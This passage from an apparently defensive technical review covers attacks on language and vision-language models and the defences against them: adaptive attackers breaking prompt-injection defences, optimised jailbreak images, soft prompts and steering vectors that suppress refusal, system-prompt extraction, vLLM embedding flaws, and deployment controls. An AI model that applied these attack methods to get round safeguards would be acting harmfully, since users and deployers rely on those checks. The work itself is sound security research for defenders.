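| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful answers | 100% |
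| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains agents to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the model can still repeat a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with a different request and compares its actions | 95% |

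Some of these falls were very large. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's own attacks.

The attackers used language models to write an attack, observe the result and try again. In one version, the attacking model also learned from its scores through reinforcement learning. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. At least one participant solved each of these tasks, but that doesn't show how often a typical participant succeeded.

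For agents, AgentDojo automatically checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task. For jailbreaks, the researchers used requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They also checked every successful attack by hand, because an attack could score well without defeating the defence. Against StruQ, for example, the learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo the phrase but didn't show that the defence had failed.

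All 12 defences protect against text attacks, and none uses an optimised image, soft prompt or steering vector. Two of the results are still relevant to continuous defences. RPO, the closest text equivalent of a defensive soft prompt, failed almost completely. GCG had succeeded only 28.8% of the time against StruQ, the retraining alternative to DefensiveTokens, whereas the learning attacker succeeded every time. The two tests differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that GCG's 48.8% success rate against DefensiveTokens underestimates what a stronger attacker could achieve.

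He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, retested seven of the 12 defences, again with text only. For each defence, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points. Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had picked as vulnerable.

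Adaptive attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign also succeeded much less often here than in *The Attacker Moves Second*, at most 50% of the time compared with 71% to 96%. The two studies used different models and put different amounts of effort into their attacks, so any adaptive success rate is best read as a minimum. The same applies to the defence that He and colleagues propose, which trains the model to reason about whether each action follows from the user's request. It kept the success rates of all six adaptive attacks below 10%, but several earlier defences had equally good figures until other people attacked them.

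### Cleaning the picture

The simplest defence against an optimised image is to disturb it before the model sees it. In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) show why this works. LLaVA-1.5's encoder cuts a picture into squares 14 pixels wide. In one example, moving an attacked picture sideways by three pixels restored the correct answer, but moving it by 14 pixels, which carries the contents of each square intact into the next, did not. The attack therefore seems to depend on how its pixels line up inside the squares. The same pattern appeared on newer Qwen and InternVL models.

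SmoothShift blurs the picture slightly, then shifts, rotates or rescales it. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 4/255 and wanted the model to answer wrongly.

| Cleaning | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 10.9% |
| Fewer colour levels | 48.0% | 16.3% |
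| Random transformations | 44.5% | 23.3% |
| Smoothing by total variation | 46.3% | 33.6% |
| SmoothShift | 45.8% | 42.4% |

SmoothShift recovers most of the accuracy lost to the attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than three points, but the attacker in this test didn't know the images would be cleaned. Chen and colleagues also optimised attacks through SmoothShift and report that it still did better than no defence. The undefended model gets only 11% right, so a defence could beat it and still fail on most pictures.

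*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested image cleaning against attacks that did not take it into account. The attacks alter a photograph so that the model carries out a different task from the one the user typed. On a version of MiniGPT-4, they always worked with ordinary photographs when no cleaning was used. JPEG compression cut the success rate to 13%, random resizing and padding to 14%, and small random rotations to 23%. SmoothVLM, which combines the model's answers to several randomly masked copies of the picture, cut it to zero. With photographs containing text, the success rate was 21% after JPEG compression, 33% after resizing and padding, 31% after rotation and 5% with SmoothVLM.

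JPEG can be much less effective against other attacks. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), it lowered the average success rate across eight VLMs only from 43.3% to 29.4%, and it lowered the success rate of the misdescription attack by Jia and colleagues by only about five points, from 85%. A deployer can't infer from JPEG's effect on one attack how well it will work against another.

Diffusion cleaning is more thorough. It adds random noise to the picture, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attack with it. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, found that some of the disturbance remains. With strong attack images, MiniGPT-4 gave toxic answers to 67.2% of test prompts. Cleaning cut this to 44.5%, about the same as for a harmless picture with random noise added (44.1%), but well above the 34.8% for the harmless picture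 alone. A small amount of diffusion had apparently turned the attack into ordinary noise, which also made the model less safe.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained VLMs to tolerate noise as well. On InternVL2, attack images still succeeded 70.6% of the time after this training, but only 33.4% when the researchers also cleaned the images. The training lowered the model's MM-Vet score on harmless tasks from 59.9 to 56.2. The researchers used the same kind of jailbreak image as Qi and colleagues and did not account for the cleaning when optimising it.

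Fine print is a particular problem for diffusion cleaning. Lin and colleagues found that shrinking pictures to the 256 by 256 pixels that the diffusion model expects lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's TextVQA score by 35.7 points. Cleaning the picture in full-size tiles reduced the loss to 4.0 points, but only when they cleaned each picture 20 times and took a vote on the answer. With four cleanings, the loss was 10.8 points. Each cleaning takes 1.4 seconds, so 20 cleanings take 28 seconds of computation per picture.

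Diffusion cleaning still gave considerable protection. In the main test, an agent chose one of five products on a shopping page, and an attacker had altered the photograph of a wrong one. The agent chose correctly on 85% of 60 pages with diffusion cleaning, but on at most 40% with JPEG compression, coarser colours or added noise, at settings that damaged ordinary pages no more than diffusion cleaning did. The attacker in this comparison knew the agent's model but not the cleaning method.

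### Removing the tokens that carry the attack

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, clean the picture after the encoder has turned it into visual tokens. They blanked out short runs of tokens from a successful attack image and found that most runs made no difference, while a few stopped the attack. Their defence tries to find those few. It gives each visual token eⱼ the score

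sⱼ = ‖∇ₑⱼ ‖h₁‖‖

where h₁ is the activation from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. The score measures how strongly a small change to the visual token would change the size of that activation. The defence then sets the top-scoring 5% of tokens to zero, which would be about 29 of the 576 in LLaVA-1.5. This raised the average response time only from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

Against fixed jailbreak images with changes of up to 32/255, the defence cut the success rate from 82.7% to 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. The attacker blanked the image's most influential tokens at every step of the search, so the image had to work without them. After 1,000 steps, 19.1% of attacks succeeded. At a limit of 64/255, the rate was 31.8%, compared with 68.2% for ordinary attacks on the undefended model. A version of the attack that used a smooth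 approximation of the blanking made no progress in 10,000 steps. Its optimisation was unstable, so the failure is only weak evidence that such attacks can't work.

Token suppression still prevented about three-quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded without it at the lower limit, and about half at the higher one. ASTRA, the steering defence, prevented only about one-seventh on Qwen2-VL when the attacker knew about it. Token suppression is therefore one of the more promising results for images. The paper's main text describes virtually no loss on ordinary tasks, but an appendix reports that Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score fell from 62.3 to 56.8. Accuracy on a test of very small objects in large pictures also fell, from 67.6% to 61.8%.

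### Clean first, then add the pattern

A deployer might want to combine cleaning with a visual safety prompt, and could clean the image before or after adding the defender's pattern. Cleaning it afterwards is risky because the pattern, like an attack, is an optimised arrangement of pixels, so a blur or a three-pixel shift could weaken it too.

*DP^2-VL* (2026) provides some evidence from a related use. It adds small protective changes to private photographs to stop a VLM trained on them from identifying the people and their affiliations. JPEG compression weakened this protection, stronger compression weakened it more, and diffusion cleaning removed more of it than JPEG did.

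The deployer should therefore clean the user's picture first and add the pattern last, and train the pattern on cleaned pictures so that it suits what the model will receive. That may not be enough if the model runs on someone else's servers, since the provider may resize or compress the image after the deployer adds the pattern. Token suppression can't run before the pattern is added, because it acts after the encoder. A good defensive border strongly influences the start of the answer, which is what the suppression score measures, so the deployer would have to exempt the border's tokens from blanking.

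### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose that a defence stops 99% of attempts and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. A defence that stops 99.9% only postpones this, since the chance reaches 63% after 1,000 attempts.

A limit on attempts changes n. If each account gets five, the chance per account is 4.9%, but an attacker with 20 accounts is back to 63%. Bans can help more. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that the deployer notices a failed attempt and closes the account. The chance that the account succeeds before it is closed is

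p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 1% and d = 10%, this is about 9%, however patient the attacker is. Ten accounts would raise it to about 62%, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

If attempts are not independent, the true chance can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. If the 1% consists of a few requests that always get through, an attacker who wants something else gains nothing from trying 100 times. Resending a failed image also adds little. But an attacker who learns from each failure does better than predicted.

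Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) measured this with text in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Their automated attacker tried to extract three secrets from a model's instructions, making ten attempts per round and building on whatever had worked best. One defence put security rules both before and after the other instructions. In the first 25 rounds, 0.4% of attacks extracted anything, and the worst leak scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In round 277, the score jumped to 0.95. Apart from a filter on the model's answers, the other four defences they tested singly also broke abruptly, between rounds 39 and 247, so a short test would have missed nearly all of this leakage.

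If the model is open, an attacker can run all 1,000 optimisation steps against token suppression on their own computer, and the deployer sees only the finished image. Rate limits therefore don't restrict the search. They also do little against an outsider who plants an image on a web page, because the requests come from the accounts of honest visitors. Banning those accounts would punish the visitors instead of the attacker.

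### Keeping patterns secret and changing them

Defenders can object that these informed attackers know too much, since a company need not publish its border or its cleaning settings. The gap between the fixed and informed results shows roughly how much such secrecy helps. For token suppression, the gap was 18 points at one limit and 32 at the other, which is a real benefit. But a provider doesn't get this benefit for tokens or weights that it releases publicly.

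Secrecy protects a defence less when the attacker can watch the system respond. MELON depends on a hidden request that the attacker isn't supposed to know. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. The attacker found most of the successful injections by trial and error.

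Changing the pattern regularly would make stolen or inferred knowledge of it go out of date, but an attacker who knows the general type of defence can prepare for many versions of it. Lin and colleagues tested a comparable case with JPEG compression, in which the defender used quality 20. Attacks built to survive qualities from 60 to 95 left the model's accuracy at 70.6% on questions about text in pictures. Adding an attack built for qualities from 10 to 95, a range that includes the defender's setting, lowered it to 58.5%. The attacker could therefore weaken the defence without knowing the exact setting, although the defence kept much of its effect.

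The same might be true of borders. A model with a new border is in some ways a near copy of the model with the old one, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image optimised on eight near copies of a model usually jailbroke a ninth. An attacker with the public weights could train several borders and optimise one image across them all. If that works, changing the border would force the attacker to do some extra computation but wouldn't make the attack much less likely to succeed.

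### Layers and output filters

Two layers that each stop 90% of attacks would together stop 99% if they failed independently. An attacker who optimises against both looks for attacks that both will miss. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that its attacks got past both single detectors and combinations of them, though it still recommends detectors as a low-overhead way to stop unsophisticated attackers.

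Deep and colleagues report results more favourable to layering. They combined all the defences that had broken separately, and only 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted anything. The most successful attack scored 0.10, whereas extracting a single complete secret would have scored at least 0.30. Each defence on its own had broken in fewer than 2,800 attacks. The combination might also have broken with more attacks, but it made the attacker's job much harder.

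Deep and colleagues got their most striking result with an output filter, ordinary program code that blocks any answer containing text from the secret instructions. The scoring program recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but it looked for leaks in much the same way as the filter, by matching exact text. If the model had spelled out a password letter by letter or encoded it, the filter would have let it through and the scoring program would have counted the answer as safe. They acknowledge this weakness. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

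An exact filter still has one advantage over every other defence here, because no image or prompt can change the rule it applies. It works well against attacks that need a recognisable output, such as Bailey and colleagues' malicious link, because a deployer could block every link and address that isn't on an approved list. Jailbreaks are harder to filter because harmful instructions can take endless forms. Filtering them requires another model, which an attacker can also try to fool. When an altered picture makes a model describe a violent scene as harmless, the answer contains nothing for a filter to block.

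## How should deployers govern inputs that are not text?

No defence tested so far reliably stops an informed attacker, so a deployer also has to decide who may use each channel. A product that handles pictures usually has to accept them from strangers. Very few products need raw embeddings or steering vectors from outside the company, so deployers should refuse them by default. Deployers should manage their own image borders, soft prompts and vectors much as software teams manage code, with version records, tests and a way to undo changes. These controls matter more for optimised files than for written instructions, because nobody can check an optimised file by reading it.

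### The security record of vLLM's embedding inputs

vLLM, the widely used program for running language models, can accept embeddings in place of text. An operator has to switch this feature on, and vLLM's developers attach a warning: "Only enable this flag for trusted users!" The reason they give is that embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the server.

Between November 2025 and August 2026, four flaws in how vLLM handles embeddings became public. Each has its own number in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws.

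| Disclosed | Flaw | Possible effect | Version first listed as the fix | Version that fixed the underlying fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Prompt embeddings with invalid contents (CVE-2025-62164) | Crash, possibly control of the server | 0.11.1 | 0.13.0 |
| November 2025 | Image embeddings of the wrong shape (CVE-2025-62372) | Crash | 0.11.1 | 0.14.0 |
| July 2026 | Requests containing only embeddings, on some models (CVE-2026-55514) | Crash | 0.24.0 | 0.24.0 |
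| August 2026 | A gap in the check added for the first flaw (CVE-2026-73557) | Invalid embeddings get past the check | 0.26.0 | 0.26.0 |

The first flaw was the most serious, because malformed embeddings could corrupt the server's memory and might let an attacker run their own code on the machine. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* recorded no exploitation as of 24 November 2025, four days after the flaw became public.

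NVD's *CVE-2025-62164*, from the US government's vulnerability database, lists 0.11.1 as the patched version, but that version only turned embedding input off by default. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), a January advisory, warned that attackers could still crash a server if its operator had turned the feature back on. Version 0.13.0 added the missing check. The advisory later received its own catalogue number, so OSV's *CVE-2026-56340* describes the same flaw, not a fifth one.

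The flaw in image embeddings followed the same course. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025), it dated from version 0.5.5 and affected even multimodal models not meant to accept embeddings. vLLM's *GHSA-pmqf-x6x8-p7qw* (2025) advised operators to admit only trusted users or accept only text, but noted that accepting only text would defeat the purpose of a multimodal model. In January 2026, vLLM's *DoS via incorrect shape of multimodal embedding inputs* (2026) reported that the first fix had again only added a switch, and gave 0.14.0 as the patched version. GitLab's entry still listed 0.11.1 as the patched version in May.

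An operator who needed embeddings and trusted the version number in a database could therefore have run a vulnerable server for months. The new default protected everyone else by turning the feature off.

The 2026 flaws show how a feature gains new weak points as it grows. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) describes a crash that any authorised caller could trigger with a single request on models that use a particular method of encoding positions. Earlier vLLM documentation describes only one interface that accepts embeddings, while the current version also describes embeddings inside chat messages. NVD's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) describes a flaw in the chat interface, where the check added for the first flaw could fail.

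### A valid embedding can still steer the model

Updating vLLM fixes these faults, but it doesn't stop correctly formed embeddings that push the model towards harmful behaviour. The soft prompts that Schwinn and colleagues used to get past refusal were ordinary lists of numbers of the right width, so a server that checks shape and validity would accept them.

Size limits don't help either. vLLM's *Security* guide lists a default cap of 2 GiB on the memory an embedding input may use, which stops a small message from expanding until the server runs out of memory. Dynamo, NVIDIA's system for running models across many machines, allowed 10 MB in version 0.9.1. That is enough for about 600 embeddings of width 4,096 at 32 bits per number, whereas DefensiveTokens used only five to change a model's behaviour.

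The interface also determines how much of the prompt a caller controls. In vLLM's Completions interface, a caller who sends embeddings has to supply the entire prompt, including the system prompt and the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The chat interface adds the markers, but it accepts embeddings in any message, including the system message. A deployer that relies on safety instructions in the system message therefore has to write that message itself and let the caller supply only the user's part.

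A reasonable test of whether to trust a caller is whether the deployer would let it rewrite the system prompt. The deployer's own search service might pass this test, but a paying customer usually wouldn't, even one that is unlikely to crash the server.

What a hostile caller could achieve depends on whether the model's weights are public. If they are, the caller can optimise a soft prompt on their own hardware and send the result. Gupta and colleagues found that soft prompts often carry over between fine-tuned versions of the same model, so fine-tuning the public model first may not protect the deployer. With a closed model, the caller has no gradients and would have to search by trial and error, using requests that the provider can count and limit.

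A server could compare each input embedding with the model's embedding table and reject any that matches no real token. This would make the accepted inputs readable as text and block soft prompts. But callers could then send the same inputs as text, so the check would remove most of the reason for accepting embeddings.

### Do embeddings keep a prompt private?

NVIDIA has presented the same feature differently. Its *Prompt Embeddings* page for Dynamo 0.9.1 calls embeddings a "secure alternative input method", on the grounds that an application can convert sensitive data before it reaches the server. The *Reference Guide* for a later version of Dynamo describes the feature without that claim, but the *Prompt Embeddings* page for NIM, another NVIDIA product for running models, still makes it.

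The sample code on the NIM page shows why the claim is weak. It takes the question "Tell me about France's capital", looks up each token in the model's own embedding table and sends the resulting vectors. The server holds the same table, so its operator can recover the question by comparing each vector with the table's rows, of which Llama 3.1 has roughly 128,000. The server also returns the answer as plain text.

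Further processing doesn't necessarily hide the words. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) considers a model split across several parties' machines, where one party tries to reconstruct the prompt from the activations that the previous party passes on. The paper reports recovering tokens with 88.4% accuracy in one test. The sample code doesn't scramble the embeddings, but a customer could get more privacy by scrambling them in a way that only the customer knew, as long as the model could still use them.

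Embeddings keep readable text out of ordinary request logs. This may protect the prompt from someone who sees only the logs, but it also hides the request from the deployer's text filters and from anyone investigating misuse. On NIM, the usage record may count the prompt as zero tokens, so a limit based on prompt length could miss these requests.

When a request contains both text and embeddings, vLLM puts the embeddings before the text, NIM forbids the combination, and Dynamo 0.9.1 ignores the text. A filter in front of Dynamo that read only the text field could therefore approve a harmless sentence that the model never received. Deployers should screen the input that the model will process, and reject the request if they can't.

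### What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to guard against adversarial images. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit or job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to cause a model to "make a mistake".

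A loan document with a hidden pattern that leads a bank's model to approve a bad loan fits this description well. A jailbreak fits less well, because the model may do exactly what the user asked, and its "mistake" is failing to refuse. Article 15 doesn't mention embeddings or activation steering, but it also requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, which could cover a hostile soft prompt. That requirement fits the formatting vectors tested by Xiong and colleagues poorly, because there was no attacker and the deployer weakened refusal by accident. The general duty of robustness seems a better basis for requiring tests in that case.

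Legal researchers have also found the Act's wording difficult. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) argues that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. It also identifies shortcomings in the provisions for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

Deployers also have more time to prepare than the original Act allowed. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk duties, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

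Technical standards are meant to turn these general words into checks. A company that follows an EU harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft on cybersecurity, entered its enquiry stage in May 2026 and is planned for publication in January 2027. Its scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, names adversarial examples and includes objective criteria for deciding whether a safeguard is adequate. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and pointed companies to a voluntary code of practice.

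ETSI (2026), another European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in January. They cover the whole life of a system and address risks such as data poisoning. The requirements could help a company organise its controls, but the company still has to decide what steering strength is safe.

The developers of serving software give more concrete instructions. vLLM's guide warns that the API key protects only some of the server's routes, and that at least one unprotected route gives the same access to the model. It recommends putting a proxy in front of the server to admit only approved routes, authenticate callers, limit request rates and keep logs. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Guidelines* for Dynamo also call for a gateway that authenticates callers, and advise operators to disable optional features they don't need. NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* page says that Dynamo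 rejects all images and other media until the operator explicitly enables them.

These practices already exist, and following them deals with much of the conventional security problem, but none of them tests whether an authorised, well-formed input changes the model's behaviour.

### The dispute over open interfaces

Locking these channels also hinders the safety tools that use them. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM Hook v0*, complain that vLLM gives developers too little access to a model's internal states, which prevents them, for example, from detecting adversarial prompts through attention patterns or adjusting answers by activation steering. Their plug-in makes both possible. Defences such as ASTRA and CARE need this kind of access, as do auditors checking whether a model has lost a dangerous ability or the ability is only hidden.

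In the examples in PyPI's *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, the request includes the steering vector, its strength, and the layers and positions to change. This lets a researcher try hundreds of vectors without restarting the server. On a public server with the same plug-in, any customer who could send a steering vector could try to subtract the refusal direction.

Much of the dispute goes away once a deployer separates permission to read a model's internal states from permission to change them. Steering has to change these states, but Ko and Chen's attention-based detector only has to read them, so a deployer can give its monitoring software read access without giving anyone write access. Reading still carries a privacy risk. GitHub's *vLLM Hook* lists disk storage among its options, and the inversion research suggests that stored activations can reveal what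 users wrote, so they deserve the same protection as the prompts.

It also matters whose code has access. Ko and Chen make a strong case that a deployer should be able to program its own model, but this doesn't require opening the interface to customers. A deployer that wants to offer customers some control could publish a menu of tested vectors, from which the caller picks a name and a strength within a fixed range. The deployer would have to test combinations too. If refusal depends roughly on a score w · h, two vectors v₁ and v₂ change the score by

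α₁(w · v₁) + α₂(w · v₂)

Two vectors that each have too small an effect to matter alone may together stop a model from refusing harmful requests. A deployer that offers ten vectors has 45 pairs to test, so it might reasonably allow only one vector at a time.

Access is hardest to govern for outside researchers who study closed models, because a menu of preset options is useless for finding unknown weaknesses. Researchers can experiment freely on open models, but their findings may not hold for the strongest closed ones. The best compromise is probably to give approved researchers a separate copy of the model, with full access to embeddings and activations but no customer data and no tools that can act on the outside world. The provider would still choose whom to approve, so it could exclude its critics. An independent body could choose instead, but then more people would handle a sensitive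 system.

Closing a hosted interface to an open model does very little to stop a determined attacker, who can download the weights. But closing it still protects the deployer's server, its other customers and any email account or payment system connected to the model.

### Controls for each channel

The table sets out a reasonable policy for a company that runs its own model. Italics mark existing practice in vLLM or Dynamo, and everything else is a proposal.

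| | Pixels | Embeddings | Steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may write to the channel | Customers may upload pictures; only a release team may change the company's own pattern | *Trusted callers only*, meaning those who could be allowed to edit the system prompt | The company's own services; customers at most choose from a tested menu |
| What people can inspect | The visible scene, but not the effect of an optimised pattern | *Shape, size and validity*; the text, if every vector matches a real token | Layers, strength and overlap with the refusal direction, but not the full effect |
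| Default | *Off in Dynamo until the operator enables media*; on where the product needs pictures | *Off* | Off, with no steering field accepted from outside |
| What to log | Hashes of the upload and the processed picture; version of the pattern | Caller, hash and number of vectors | Caller, hash of the vector, layers, positions and strength |
| How to test | The same pictures with and without the pattern, including attacks optimised with it in place | Harmful and harmless requests with and without the soft prompt; malformed inputs | Harmful requests, known jailbreaks and ordinary work at each permitted strength |
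| How to withdraw a control | Return to the previous pattern, or to a written prompt and an image filter | Remove the soft prompt; turn off the feature if nothing else needs it | Set the strength to zero, then remove the vector |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one bit. It lets a company prove which pattern was in use on a given day without storing another copy with every request, but it can't prove that the pattern is safe. A company that checks the hash of a downloaded steering vector knows only that it has the vector the publisher released. Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed that such a vector can suppress refusal as well as having its advertised effect.

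Hashes are also not enough to reproduce an attack, so if a customer's picture makes the model misbehave, investigators need the picture itself. The company should therefore keep flagged uploads for a limited time under restricted access, and keep only hashes of the rest.

### Versions, retests and audits

NVIDIA already tells operators of Dynamo to pin the exact version of each model and software image they run. The same rule should apply to optimised files. The record for each file should include its hash, the objective and data used to make it, the test results and the person who approved it. It should also include the exact model version the file was made for, because these files easily lose their effect on other models.

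The record should also include the software that prepares pictures, because a library update that changes how the server resizes them could weaken the border even if the model and the border file stay the same. Deployers can check for such changes with little effort by sending a fixed reference picture through the whole pipeline every day and comparing the pixels that reach the encoder with a stored copy. The comparison needs a small tolerance because processors may round numbers differently.

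Retests need more requests than most teams would guess. Suppose a border resists 84% of harmful requests and the company wants to know whether a model update has made it worse. With 500 requests on each version, the company has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall of seven percentage points. For the same chance of detecting a four-point fall, it needs about 1,440 on each. Testing both versions on the same requests reduces these numbers, because differences between requests then add less variation. The company should also optimise new attacks against the updated system.

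An auditor has a harder job than the company's own testers, because the auditor may have to consider whether someone built a second purpose into the file. Running the same requests with and without the file will show its common effects. But if the hidden purpose affects only one request in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 requests has about a 26% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore ask who could profit from the file and directly test the subjects where they would benefit, such as recommendations of the supplier's own products. Access to the training data and code helps, as does repeating the training independently, but neither is conclusive if someone has tampered with the data.

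### An insurer adds a border to customers' pictures

In this invented example, an insurer's customers send photographs of damage and receipts to a claims assistant. The insurer runs Qwen2-VL-7B on its own servers with vLLM and is considering adding a border like DAVSP's to every upload. The traffic is also invented, but the performance figures come from the tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues.

The insurer should first work out whether it needs the border at all. With a written safety prompt alone, the model resisted 96.8% of the harmful requests in FigStep, and with the border it resisted 99.2%. The border therefore stops 2.4 more attacks in every 100. It also lowered the model's reading score by three points. Suppose that this means three more misread documents in every 100, that one upload in five is a document, and that the insurer considers a harmful answer 1,000 times as bad as a misread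 receipt. If a fraction q of uploads are attacks, the border is worth adding when

q × 0.024 × 1,000 > 0.2 × 0.03

which means when more than one upload in 4,000 is an attack. An insurer that knows its customers by name may well see fewer. It would then do better to keep the written prompt and add the border only to uploads that another check has flagged.

Suppose instead that anyone can use the assistant on the company's website, attacks are more common, and the insurer decides to use the border. It trains the border on the exact model it runs. The upload service cleans and resizes each picture, then adds the border last.

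The insurer then has to make sure every picture goes through this service before it reaches the model. The insurer puts vLLM behind a proxy that accepts requests only from the upload service. It also blocks every route it doesn't use and leaves embedding input off. Without these steps, someone who found the server's address might be able to send a picture without the border, and the pattern that took months to develop would have no effect.

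vLLM's cache creates a less obvious risk. A caller may attach an identifier to each picture so that the server can reuse earlier work, and if two different pictures have the same identifier, the server uses the first for both. An insurer that used claim numbers as identifiers could end up having the model assess an old photograph, or the right photograph with a border that the company had already withdrawn. If the upload service leaves the identifier out, vLLM hashes the picture's contents, which avoids the problem.

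The insurer starts by adding the border to a random share of uploads and comparing the results with the rest. It decides in advance which results would make it stop. If the model normally refuses 1% of genuine claims, the insurer needs about 7,700 uploads in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%. For each upload, it logs the versions of the model and the border, the hashes of the picture before and after processing, and whether the model refused.

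If something goes wrong, one setting returns the system to the written prompt and a separate image filter. The insurer tests this setting before launch, because an untested fallback may fail when the company needs it. The server also won't start if the model version doesn't match the one in the border's record. Otherwise an engineer could install a better model and keep the old border, which would still shrink every photograph but might no longer protect anything.

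The company should tell customers that it adds a border to their pictures to prevent misuse, and that the border can make small print harder for the model to read. It should disclose the exact pixels to an auditor bound by confidentiality, but not to customers, because they would help an attacker. When a customer disputes a decision, the company should rerun the original upload with and without the border, on the model version recorded in the log. If the two answers differ, a person should decide the claim.
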